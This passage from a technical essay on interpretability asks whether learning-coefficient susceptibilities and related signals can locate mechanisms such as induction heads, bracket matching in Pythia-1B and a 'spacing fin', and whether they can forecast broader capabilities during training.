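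Samples from outside the region were still informative. In an earlier sweep with even weaker localization, the estimates for individual components had an adjusted correlation of 0.46 with the probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket. The local measures did not track this probe. But changes in the estimates from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02 with changes in the probe, so the estimates followed the slow development of this information and not its timing.

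#### What carries over to susceptibilities

The Fisher trace correlations themselves don't apply to susceptibilities, because a Fisher trace is one number per component, while susceptibilities are used to compare how that component responds to different tokens. A trend shared by the whole model may cancel in such comparisons, especially after one subtracts each token's mean across components.

The sampling problem probably carries over to the susceptibility studies of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which used γ = 300. If the chains run long enough, this allows each weight a standard deviation of 0.058 in flat directions. That is two to four times the size of typical weights in Pythia-1B, which are between about 0.013 and 0.024, judging from the displacements that Ji and colleagues report. Weight sizes may differ between the models, and the susceptibility studies used a different sampler. Measuring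 how far their samples' predictions are from those of the trained models would take very little computation.

Redundancy is a more basic difficulty. Suppose two components have strengths a and b, both trained to 1, and the network's output is a + b − ab, with a correct value of 1. If b stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever a is, and vice versa. But if both fall to zero, so does the output. Changing either strength alone never changes the loss, so f_C is zero for both components, and so is their susceptibility to every token, even though removing both would make the output wrong.

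Pythia-1B's first layer came close to this. At step 32,000, removing all eight attention heads together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the drops from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.078. By the end of training, removing them together lowered the preference by 1.56, and the individual drops added up to 1.33.

Moving the weights of all eight heads together, the obvious remedy, has not clearly worked for the learning coefficient. The joint estimate rose from 1.07 at step 8,000 to 1.80 at step 32,000 and 3.90 at the end of training, while the joint ablation effect rose and then fell. This comparison covers only three checkpoints, and nobody has tried the same thing with susceptibilities.

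Components also change roles during training. On strings with two kinds of bracket, one head in layer 7 contributed most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and a third at the end. A list of responsive components made at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong at the next.

### From a mechanism to behaviour

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect susceptibilities to matter for behaviour. In Watanabe's theory, the learning coefficient determines how quickly a Bayesian model's error on new data falls as the dataset grows. If a susceptibility is the rate of change of a component's learning coefficient, it measures how sensitive this error is to a token's frequency.

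However, a susceptibility is only loosely related to that rate of change, and the argument assumes that the checkpoint stays at a minimum when the data shift. The error is also an average over all text. A model can lower it without getting better at any task a user would recognise, and a new ability that matters in one sentence out of a million hardly changes it.

Measured capability also depends on the choice of score. In the bracket strings, Pythia-1B ranked the correct closing bracket above every other token only 59.5% of the time, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which would have been legal at most positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. This second score is the fair measure of matching because it tests whether the model can identify which bracket is open, whereas the first also depends on whether the model predicts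 a closing bracket at that point.

A component can be part of the mechanism and still lower accuracy. Removing the directions that encode the answer from any one of the last three MLPs raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The removal test therefore makes most sense when applied to a whole circuit.

### Three cases

The induction circuit, bracket matching and the spacing fin satisfy the premises to very different degrees.

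| | Induction circuit | Bracket matching | Spacing fin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed computation | well supported | some support | well supported |
| Pattern in the data | clear, but defined in advance | mixed with other patterns | clear: runs of spacing tokens |
| Components | five heads, confirmed in other ways | three of five heads confirmed | unknown |
| Behaviour | copying repeated sequences | closing brackets correctly | no established task |

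Induction comes closest to passing the test. The susceptibilities change over roughly the same period as the older scores for copying, and ablations had already shown that the induction heads help to predict repeated pairs. But the researchers knew the task and had a good idea of the circuit before they looked at the signal. A blind test would use only the second principal component to pick heads in a newly trained model, remove them, and compare accuracy on repeated random sequences with the accuracy after removing five other heads. Baker and colleagues came fairly close to this with their three additional models, because the induction heads in those models were different from the ones in the original model.

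The signals have not identified **bracket matching**, although it is clearly a capability and the circuit in Pythia-1B passes the removal half of the test. In the small transformer, the third principal component also contains a head whose connection with brackets is doubtful. In Pythia-14M, the influence between left and right brackets changed sign during training. This shows when the change happened and which two classes of token were involved, but it doesn't identify a component or provide a score. Nobody has yet computed susceptibilities for the Pythia-1B circuit. If its 26 components stood out from the other 118 in their responses to closing brackets, that would be the best evidence so far that susceptibilities can locate a mechanism in a larger model.

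**The spacing fin** is the most interesting of the three cases because it is the only one where researchers saw the signal before they had a hypothesis, but it is also the furthest from passing. Wang and colleagues say that the fin is not obviously produced by a few heads, so there are no specific heads to remove. One possible task is continuing indented code, where the model has to stop producing spaces at the depth set by earlier lines. If accuracy on unfamiliar depths improved as the fin grew, it would be plausible to describe the fin as counting spaces.

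### Patterns in the next token and broader abilities

All three cases concern regularities that one can recognise at a single token, but success at abilities such as multi-step reasoning depends on a long series of tokens. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 90% to 99%, the share of problems solved rises from 35% to 90%, while the loss on each step falls by less than 0.1. A signal built from single-token losses could therefore change very little while the ability changes a lot.

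Tokens that look like reasoning are also poor evidence of it. Gordon and colleagues found clusters for words such as "thus" and for "True" and "False" answers. These show that Pythia-14M processes the tokens within each cluster similarly, and perhaps that it can detect where a conclusion or an answer belongs. They don't show whether the conclusion follows or the answer is right.

Models can learn simple patterns long before they gain broader abilities. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how an open model, OLMo 2, scored on two kinds of test during training. One covered 67 features of English grammar and word meaning, and the other used false-belief tasks, in which the model has to work out what a person thinks when that person lacks some piece of information. OLMo 2 passed 80% accuracy on the language test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300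 billion before its false-belief score settled above chance. Even then the score was erratic, and it got worse during training for stories in which the person's belief was false. The study concludes that researchers should measure the two kinds of ability separately. It did not use susceptibilities or learning coefficients, but its results suggest that a signal tracking grammar could level off long before a model learns to reason about beliefs.

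Researchers could still apply susceptibilities to broader abilities by using the loss on complete solutions to a set of problems as the observable, much as *Patterning in Practice* used losses on parts of a benchmark. But if they build the observable from a benchmark, they have already identified the capability. Susceptibilities are then useful for finding which training data affect that capability, but not for discovering the capability itself.

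No study from 2026 appears to have used component susceptibilities to predict a language model's benchmark scores or forecast an ability before it appeared. Baker and colleagues say it is an open question whether more complex analysis will reveal more complex structure in larger models.

Forecasting a capability would be a much harder test of these signals than explaining one afterward, as has been done so far, because researchers could not choose the label after seeing the result. They would have to compute the signal at an early checkpoint, then predict which task will improve and when in training, before measuring the score. The forecast would also have to be more accurate than a simple extrapolation from the model's loss and earlier scores. OLMo 2 would be a good model to test because there is a long delay between its improvement on grammar tasks and on false-belief tasks.
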